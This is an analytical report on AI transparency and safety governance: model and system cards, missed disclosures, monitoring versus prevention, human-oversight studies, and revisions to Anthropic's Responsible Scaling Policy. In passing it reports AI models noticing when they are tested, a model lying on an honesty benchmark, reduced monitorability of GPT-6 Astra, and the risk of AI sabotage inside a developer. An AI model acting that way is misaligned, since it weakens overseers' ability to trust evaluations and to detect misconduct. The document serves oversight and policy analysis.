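Documentation for less popular models is probably worse. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to convert the public pages of 97,940 models into standard inventories. Basic identifying fields were complete, but information about limitations, environmental impact and responsible use was often sparse or missing. The software may have missed some limitations that developers described in ordinary prose, but a company that screens hundreds of models automatically would have the same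 problem.

### From model cards to system cards

The developer of a smile detector, which does one job, can list its intended uses and test the relevant groups, but nobody can list in advance every use of a general-purpose model that can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. The model's behaviour in a product also depends on the filters, monitoring and access rules the company adds. Large AI companies therefore publish system cards, which cover these safeguards as well as the model.

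OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much these documents now disclose. OpenAI explains how its tests of the model's behaviour relate to the model's training, and that the results may be less reliable because the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. The company also describes its monitoring of the model in public use and makes an admission that it would have left out if it wanted only to advertise its product: Astra's "monitorability", roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is worse than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

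The main concern has also changed. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know which people a model serves badly, while the leading safety findings for Astra concern what the model might do on its own or help an attacker do. Both subjects matter, but a long document about dangerous abilities can't replace results for different groups of people when an employer wants to use the model to screen job applicants.

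### Are companies becoming more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including their training data, safety tests and how their models are used. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), was published in December 2025 and scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI, a research institute involved in the project, notes that those two companies disclosed nothing about their models' risks or their efforts to reduce them.

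Part of the fall in the average score comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. It also added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. That year, 30 percent of the companies asked for a report agreed to submit one, down from 74 percent in 2024. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

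Companies disclosed more about their safety tests than about their data, but outsiders could rarely repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

A newer assessment suggests the gap between companies remains wide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on information sharing, a category that also covers their positions on regulation. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six a D+ or lower.

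### Late and missing cards

On March 25, 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card for it. Google published the card 22 days after the release, on April 16. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, reports that the card did not mention any outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

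Critics measured this against two sets of promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish safety reports for significant new models, but the agreement set no deadline. Publishing a card after people are already using the model defeats much of its purpose but does not clearly break the agreement. The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are more specific about outside testers. In its background document, PauseAI argues that Google violated the "spirit" of the first commitment, on assessing risks, and broke the eighth outright by refusing to say whether governments had taken part in testing. The second charge is stronger because companies agreed in the eighth commitment to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so Google owed the public an answer even if no outsiders were involved.

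British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. In August 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was keeping its Seoul commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. The company separately told *Time* that it had given the institute access only after the model's March release. The statement to Fortune was therefore accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that the checks came before the release.

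Two other releases in 2025 drew similar criticism. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The dispute is partly about scope, because the White House promise covered only models more powerful than those already available. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. The company had not joined the 2023 agreement, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency about how a company assesses and limits serious risks.

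By 2026, critics were also looking for omissions in cards that companies had published on time. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, OpenAI had published the framework required by California's SB 53, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

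OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. But according to The Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI did publish related evidence about Astra, including the results on misbehaviour and monitoring. The missing tier still matters because it determines which safeguards the new framework requires. Without it, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI did what it promised, even with dozens of test results.

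### Problems that companies disclose and release anyway

A card can contain everything the developer promised and still protect nobody if the developer reports a problem and releases the model without dealing with it. Mitchell and colleagues intended cards to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its benefits outweighed its risks. The card was supposed to explain the decision to release the model, and someone else had to have the power to block the release.

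xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a clear example. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. As Gallagher recounts, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its limits to the decision to deploy.

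OpenAI's disclosure about Astra is harder to judge. Astra was more difficult to monitor than Sol, but OpenAI released it with monitoring extended to all public use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's safety summary adds that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the number of flags could also have fallen because the monitor missed more. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80. Astra would then get half as many flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80 percent, or if it misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught only half. Readers need to know how much monitorability fell before they can conclude that misbehaviour halved.

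Releasing a model with known flaws is not always a failure, since every model has some. The developer should fix the problem, restrict the model or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, by limiting its most powerful abilities in that area to a small group of trusted testers. Ordinary customers received the model without those abilities.

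### Can outsiders use what companies disclose?

Defenders of cards argue that disclosure is valuable even when the developer does nothing, because customers, journalists and regulators can use it to press for change. Perspective API's tool for detecting abusive comments, the subject of one of the original sample cards, gives this argument some support. The tool at first performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Users noticed, the developers worked on the problem, and the fifth version treated these words much more evenly. But users found the fault before the card existed, so the case is better evidence for testing each group and listening to complaints than for publishing a document.

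Outside pressure can produce more disclosure. When the Transparency Index team asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Google added a mention of outside testers to its Gemini card after public criticism and later gave more details to the press. But many companies disclosed less the following year, and the information about Gemini came too late to affect the original release.

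Customers seem to put little pressure on developers to disclose risks. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and acceptable use. Coverage depended mainly on which company wrote the card. A developer that documents risks thoroughly therefore cannot count on gaining more users, which may be why most developers still focus on the information people need to run the model.

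A law can give outsiders more leverage. The Midas Project could identify the missing risk tiers because SB 53 had forced OpenAI to publish its framework, which anyone could then compare with the system cards. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but a watchdog group has to persuade California's attorney general to bring a case.

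## What is lost when monitoring replaces prevention?

A company that knows its product can cause harm may change the product, or leave it unchanged and monitor it for harm. A preventive control, such as a locked medicine cabinet, stops a harmful event from happening. Monitoring is a detective control, like a weekly count of the pills, and identifies the event during or after it. Most organisations need both kinds, but people lose protection when somebody removes the preventive control, keeps the monitoring and reports that the safeguard is still in place.

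Occupational safety specialists rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls", with the most reliable at the top. The ranking also applies to the running app described earlier, where the danger is that a route reveals a runner's home address.

| Level | A factory that uses a toxic solvent | The running app |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the solvent | Calculate distance on the phone and upload nothing |
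| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Upload totals instead of routes |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the machine and extract the fumes | Block staff from opening individual routes |
| Administrative controls | Train workers, shorten shifts, sound alarms | Log who opens a route and review the log |
| Personal protective equipment | Give workers respirators | Advise runners to start recording away from home |

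The top three levels mostly work without anyone having to remember a rule, but the bottom two depend on people doing the right thing every day. Monitoring usually belongs with the administrative controls, because an alarm protects nobody until someone acts on it. It ranks higher when a machine detects a danger and responds in time, as a car's automatic emergency brake does.

### Why monitoring is the easier choice

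Monitoring usually takes less work to introduce than prevention, and it leaves the product unchanged. To stop uploading routes, the running-app company would have to rewrite part of the app and give up its route recommendations. It could add an access log in a few days without objections from product managers.

Monitoring also produces dated alerts and reviews that the company can show a regulator, whereas preventing a leak leaves no record. These records suit compliance staff like those who told Waldman that they document everything in case of a dispute. A company can also substitute monitoring for prevention in its written policy, for example by replacing a promise to pause development with a promise to report on risks.

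The savings from replacing prevention with monitoring may not last, because someone has to run the monitor and respond to its alerts for as long as the product is in use. Automated monitoring also uses computing power, as OpenAI found when it expanded its own monitoring in August 2026.

### How much harm gets through?

Suppose people make N harmful attempts, each of which would do the same amount of harm. A preventive control that stops a share p of them leaves the harm of N(1 − p) attempts. If a monitor detects a share d, and the company can then avert a share r of the harm in those cases, the harm of N(1 − dr) attempts remains. With 1,000 attempts and controls that each stop or detect 90 percent, prevention leaves the harm of 100 attempts. Monitoring leaves the harm of 550 if the company can avert half the harm in the cases it detects, and it matches prevention only if the company can avert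 all of it.

| Control | Calculation | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1,000 × (1 − 0.9) | 100 |
| Monitoring, half the harm still avertable | 1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) | 550 |
| Monitoring, irreversible harm | 1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0) | 1,000 |
| Prevention, then monitoring with half avertable | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.55 | 55 |

If the company can avert only half the harm, even a perfect monitor leaves 500. A faster response may therefore help more than a better detector. When the harm is irreversible, such as a death or the publication of someone's address, monitoring that starts after the event averts none of it.

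*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varied detection and correction separately in a simulation of SNAP, the US food-aid programme. At first, the AI flagged 80 percent of the errors it could detect, and reviewers corrected 80 percent of those it flagged. When reviewers checked only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target whichever figure was lowered to 60 percent. The results match, as expected from the formula, because d × r is 0.48 either way. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI misses, 24 or 25 jurisdictions reached the target.

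The formula leaves out deterrence. People who know that someone is watching may make fewer attempts, but in the example above N would have to fall from 1,000 to about 180 before monitoring alone did as well as prevention. That might happen among employees who could lose their jobs, but it is less likely among anonymous attackers. The formula also leaves out what engineers can learn from monitoring about how people misuse a product, which helps them improve the preventive control. Finally, it leaves out the problems caused by false alarms and by blocking legitimate users.

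### The test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted system that could warn of a collision and brake automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's driving software took control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the systems conflicted.

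Uber's own software could brake too, but Uber had restricted emergency braking. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

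Uber wanted to keep its cars from braking hard for dangers that did not exist. The NTSB accepted that a short delay before braking could be technically reasonable in an unfinished system, but found that the braking design increased the risk. The design left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber expected her to watch both the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over when necessary. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator to record unusual events. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that simplified the recording.

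| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar first detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the software discards her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an imminent collision and starts the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends and the alert sounds |
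| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But the software gave her no alert when the delay began, and nobody can take over a car in 0.2 seconds, so r in the formula was close to zero unless she had already noticed the danger herself.

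Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found that 18 operators had broken its phone ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash before it happened.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and kept the factory system on during tests. It also removed the one-second delay, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that warn a distracted operator immediately.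 So the technical obstacles had been solvable, although Uber resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms are easier to manage. Uber had not broken any federal vehicle standard by switching off the Volvo system, because none required one.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight policies

Many laws give people a task like the Uber operator's, supervising an automated system and correcting its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use.

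He draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and overlook evidence against it. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule algorithms in harmful ways. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

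Common remedies work poorly. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check. However, Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

Human review is difficult partly because agencies often adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The problem is greatest for predictions such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because a judge cannot look up the answer. It is smaller when the reviewer can check the facts, for example by comparing an income figure with a payslip. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the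 task alone.

Green also objects that human oversight shifts blame to people with little power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. This is closer to prevention than asking a clerk to catch errors one at a time, because it might keep an unsuitable system out of use altogether.

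### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act's oversight rules require more than a person in the process. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

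These duties cover the power to intervene well, but a reviewer can know about automation bias and still be swayed by it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes how an auditor can check compliance either by working through a checklist or by testing whether overseers notice and correct bad output.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists useful questions for a review of hiring software, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the system offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction. An employer could answer yes to both without knowing how many errors its recruiters catch. It could find out by adding some known errors to their normal work and counting the corrections, which would give an estimate of d.

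### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian male job candidates with help from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled how racially biased its recommendations were. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. The trade news site HR Dive reports that they followed severely biased recommendations about 90 percent of the time. People who would have chosen fairly by themselves therefore mostly failed to correct a severely biased AI.

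An earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), found a different pattern among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions, and others from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

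When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The discriminatory AI turned this into a preference for men, while the fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

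The experiments used different tasks, so the 90 and 55 percent figures are not directly comparable. But both experiments show why a regulator cannot judge oversight by how often reviewers disagree with an AI. Suppose an AI chooses the better of two applicants in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer reverses 45 percent of its choices at random. The reviewer corrects four or five of the AI's ten mistakes but also reverses about 40 good choices, so wrong decisions rise from 10 to about 46. Good oversight requires reviewers to overrule bad choices much more often than good ones.

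Medical studies are more favourable to AI assistance, but not necessarily to human oversight. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and others, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI assistance than with conventional resources. However, the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone. They should have done better if they reliably corrected the AI's mistakes without adding their own, although a trial can miss a small advantage.

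*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites another experiment, in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. We cannot tell from this figure whether the AI reduced the total number of errors, because it covers only their causes.

Better working conditions can help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both point out that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 percent among participants who first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. An employer could combine these measures but would still need to test whether they help its own reviewers catch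 more errors.

### When monitoring is the right choice

Prevention can also do harm by blocking people who have good reasons for what they are doing. For example, a security engineer and a criminal may ask an AI model the same question about a software flaw. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter stops 90 percent of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. The filter stops 900 harmful requests and almost 20,000 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

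The company could instead let the flagged requests through and have people review them. This makes sense if an attacker needs many requests to do serious damage, because the company can suspend the account after the first few. But reviewing the roughly 20,900 flagged requests at three minutes each would take more than 1,000 hours, so hiring one reviewer would not be an equivalent replacement for the filter.

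Paul and Nandy suggest matching the type of oversight to whether an action can be undone. A system should wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. It can take reversible actions of moderate risk immediately, as long as someone reviews them by a deadline. For other actions, reviewers can check a random sample large enough to reveal a problem. If one action in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. Paul and Nandy also recommend checking whether reviewers can keep up with the queue.

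An approval step works only if the reviewer has time to think, and many AI agents act too quickly for anyone to intervene partway through. In Paul and Nandy's example, an agent looks up information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds. Engineers can make it pause before the recommendation takes effect, but the pause loses some of the speed that made the agent attractive. A manager who then expects the reviewer to approve a case every few seconds removes the protection that the pause provided.

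Reviewers also need the authority to stop the system without first persuading the person whose sales target depends on it. A company can test this by staging a harmful event and measuring how long its staff take to notice it and stop the system. If the night-shift analyst sees the alert within a minute but needs permission from an executive who is asleep until morning, the company should assume that it won't stop any harm that can be completed overnight.

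## What happens when AI companies write and revise their own safety rules?

A frontier safety framework is partly a company's promise about when it will stop developing or deploying a model. METR points out that the first three company policies all set conditions for halting both if safeguards were inadequate. But the company also judges whether its models meet those conditions, and it can rewrite them.

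### How firm are the commitments?

The study of twelve developers' frameworks mentioned near the beginning measured how much each framework commits its company to do. The researchers scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the study's latest version, whose figures differ slightly from earlier ones, scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. Companies could therefore copy good rules about oversight from each other, but none has published equally good rules for deciding how much risk is too much.

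The researchers gave fewer points for discretionary wording, such as "we may consider" instead of "we will". A company that says it may consider a step can skip that step without breaking its commitment. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, partly because it relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Its score was one point below Meta's, although assessments that also count published research and model cards rank it well above Meta.

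These scores measure only the text. A company can earn points for having a threshold even if it is too high, and a company that promises little may do more than it promises. The organisation behind the study also helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

In one example from the study, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability. The draft wasn't binding, so xAI broke no promise, but it dropped the thresholds just when they would have started to matter.

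### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones as models became more capable. The policy implied a pause if Anthropic had not built the safeguards for the next level, since it could not train or release a model that needed them. Anthropic still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection in the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

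The first major revision came in October 2024. On its web page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the original text. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy, and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

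The company then extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for the next test rises from 1.5 months to 3, but a careful test may catch what a hurried one misses. If a hurried test finds the ability 60 percent of the time and a careful one 90 percent, the company would find it after an average of about 3.5 months with hurried tests (1.5 + 3 × 0.4/0.6) and 3.7 months with careful ones (3 + 6 × 0.1/0.9), counting the extra rounds needed after a miss. The longer interval would then barely delay detection. But if careful tests found the ability only 70 percent of the time, the average would rise to 5.6 months, and the change would have reduced protection. A large increase in a model's effective computing power also triggers new tests, which limits the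 delay in the most worrying cases.

Anthropic strengthened some requirements in the same period and weakened others.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect on the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A first sign of autonomous ability prompts more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | Ability at that level does not need them | Weaker, unless Anthropic is right about the danger |
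| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Rapid progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks | Stronger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups | Weaker, because outsiders get less warning of what will count |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Clarifies when safeguards beyond ASL-3 are necessary | Stronger |

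The May 14, 2025 change is more troubling. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

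Anthropic explains its reasoning in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The biological danger it had in mind comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they are more likely to get that access by tricking the model than by stealing it. Few employees would be able to steal one. The other danger, an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, does not generally depend on theft.

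This is an argument that the lost protection was never necessary, since Anthropic did not claim that the risk had fallen and offered no substitute. But a single employee could copy and publish the weights, giving everyone an unguarded model that nobody could recall. The timing also looks suspicious, because Anthropic would otherwise have had to meet the broader standard the following week. An innocent explanation is that people read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. The change still counts as dilution, although Anthropic disclosed it and the loss may have been small.

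### What replaced the promise to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The company no longer promised to hold back a dangerous model regardless of what its competitors did. It separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the second list. The difference is easiest to see threshold by threshold in version 3.4.

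| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
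| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research better security, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports | Protect models even against states, and against insiders with the highest level of access |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. In the other rows, the stronger security has moved to the last column. Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable models include controls on every employee, including the chief executive. Less than a year earlier, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard it was about to apply to itself. The stricter position is now a recommendation, though it doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the two concern models of very different ability.

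Version 3.0 also introduced two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what Anthropic hopes to achieve in security, alignment and other areas. The company describes these as public goals, not "hard commitments", and promises to report whether it reaches them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are, how well its safeguards work and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic considers a model significantly dangerous, it must say so even when competitors' models are just as dangerous.

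Some Roadmap goals are easier to meet than others. By April 2026, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which it could do by starting the work, even if security did not improve. It then set more detailed goals for those projects. A much more demanding goal is to develop an automated method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults.

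Risk Reports contain more than the old policy required, and a company that has to explain itself in public may behave better. But people can only learn from a report that a model is dangerous, while the old promise, if kept, would have prevented the company from releasing it. Anthropic's models had also become more capable since 2023, so lower risk cannot justify the change. The text of version 3.0 is therefore weaker than the text it replaced. It is harder to judge how much protection people lost, because Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards above ASL-3 and might not have kept its promise.

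### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic announced the change openly and defended it at length. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

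Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but governments moved slowly and increasingly prioritised economic growth and competition. Some of the safeguards that future models might need had also begun to look impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, has described the highest of its five security levels for model weights as "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

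Its main argument is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will lead the field, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Whether stopping makes the world more dangerous depends on whether that research reduces competitors' risk by more than the careful company adds. Suppose the careful company adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the risk of a catastrophe, and its competitors together add 6, for a total of 6.5. If the research had been reducing the competitors' risk by a tenth, stopping it would raise their share to about 6.7 points, so the total would go up. If the research had been reducing their risk by only a twentieth, their share would rise to about 6.3, and the total would go down. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to believe the first.

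The argument is also stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company that pauses for a few weeks to fix a safeguard, as OpenAI did with part of its training in August 2026, can still do safety research and is unlikely to lose its place in the field. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in advance, so it never had to show that a particular pause would do more harm than good.

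Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also defended the new policy, arguing that a strict promise gives a company an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means stopping, everyone whose work depends on the model will hope that it hasn't. This is a real danger when the tests are ambiguous. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised for models at this level of ability.

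That report suggests applying the safeguard whenever the company cannot rule out the danger, which would address the incentive without giving up the safeguard. An outsider could also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reduced the pressure to say that a model has not crossed it by making the consequences of crossing less burdensome, but as a result, less happens when a model does cross it.

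The collective-action argument came too late to reassure critics who had relied on the pledge. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, some of which might be less careful. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is against a company's interests, because a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Anyone who trusted Anthropic because of the pledge now has to consider whether it will also revise its other commitments once they become hard to keep.

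Anthropic's own account of what worked partly supports the critics. The company reports that the old policy pushed it to develop better filters to block dangerous biological and chemical requests, and that it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Those results came from a requirement that Anthropic had to meet before it could release a model. Anthropic hopes public goals will have the same effect, but a team under pressure can miss a goal and still release the model.

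*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reached a mixed verdict. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow, but that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. But a company that breaks a clear promise faces consequences, because customers, employees and journalists can point to the wording. If it removes the promise first, it can do the same thing without breaking its own rules.

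### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, mostly in small ways. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. That would reassure readers who feared it had ruled out pauses, but it adds no obligation, because a company is always free to pause.

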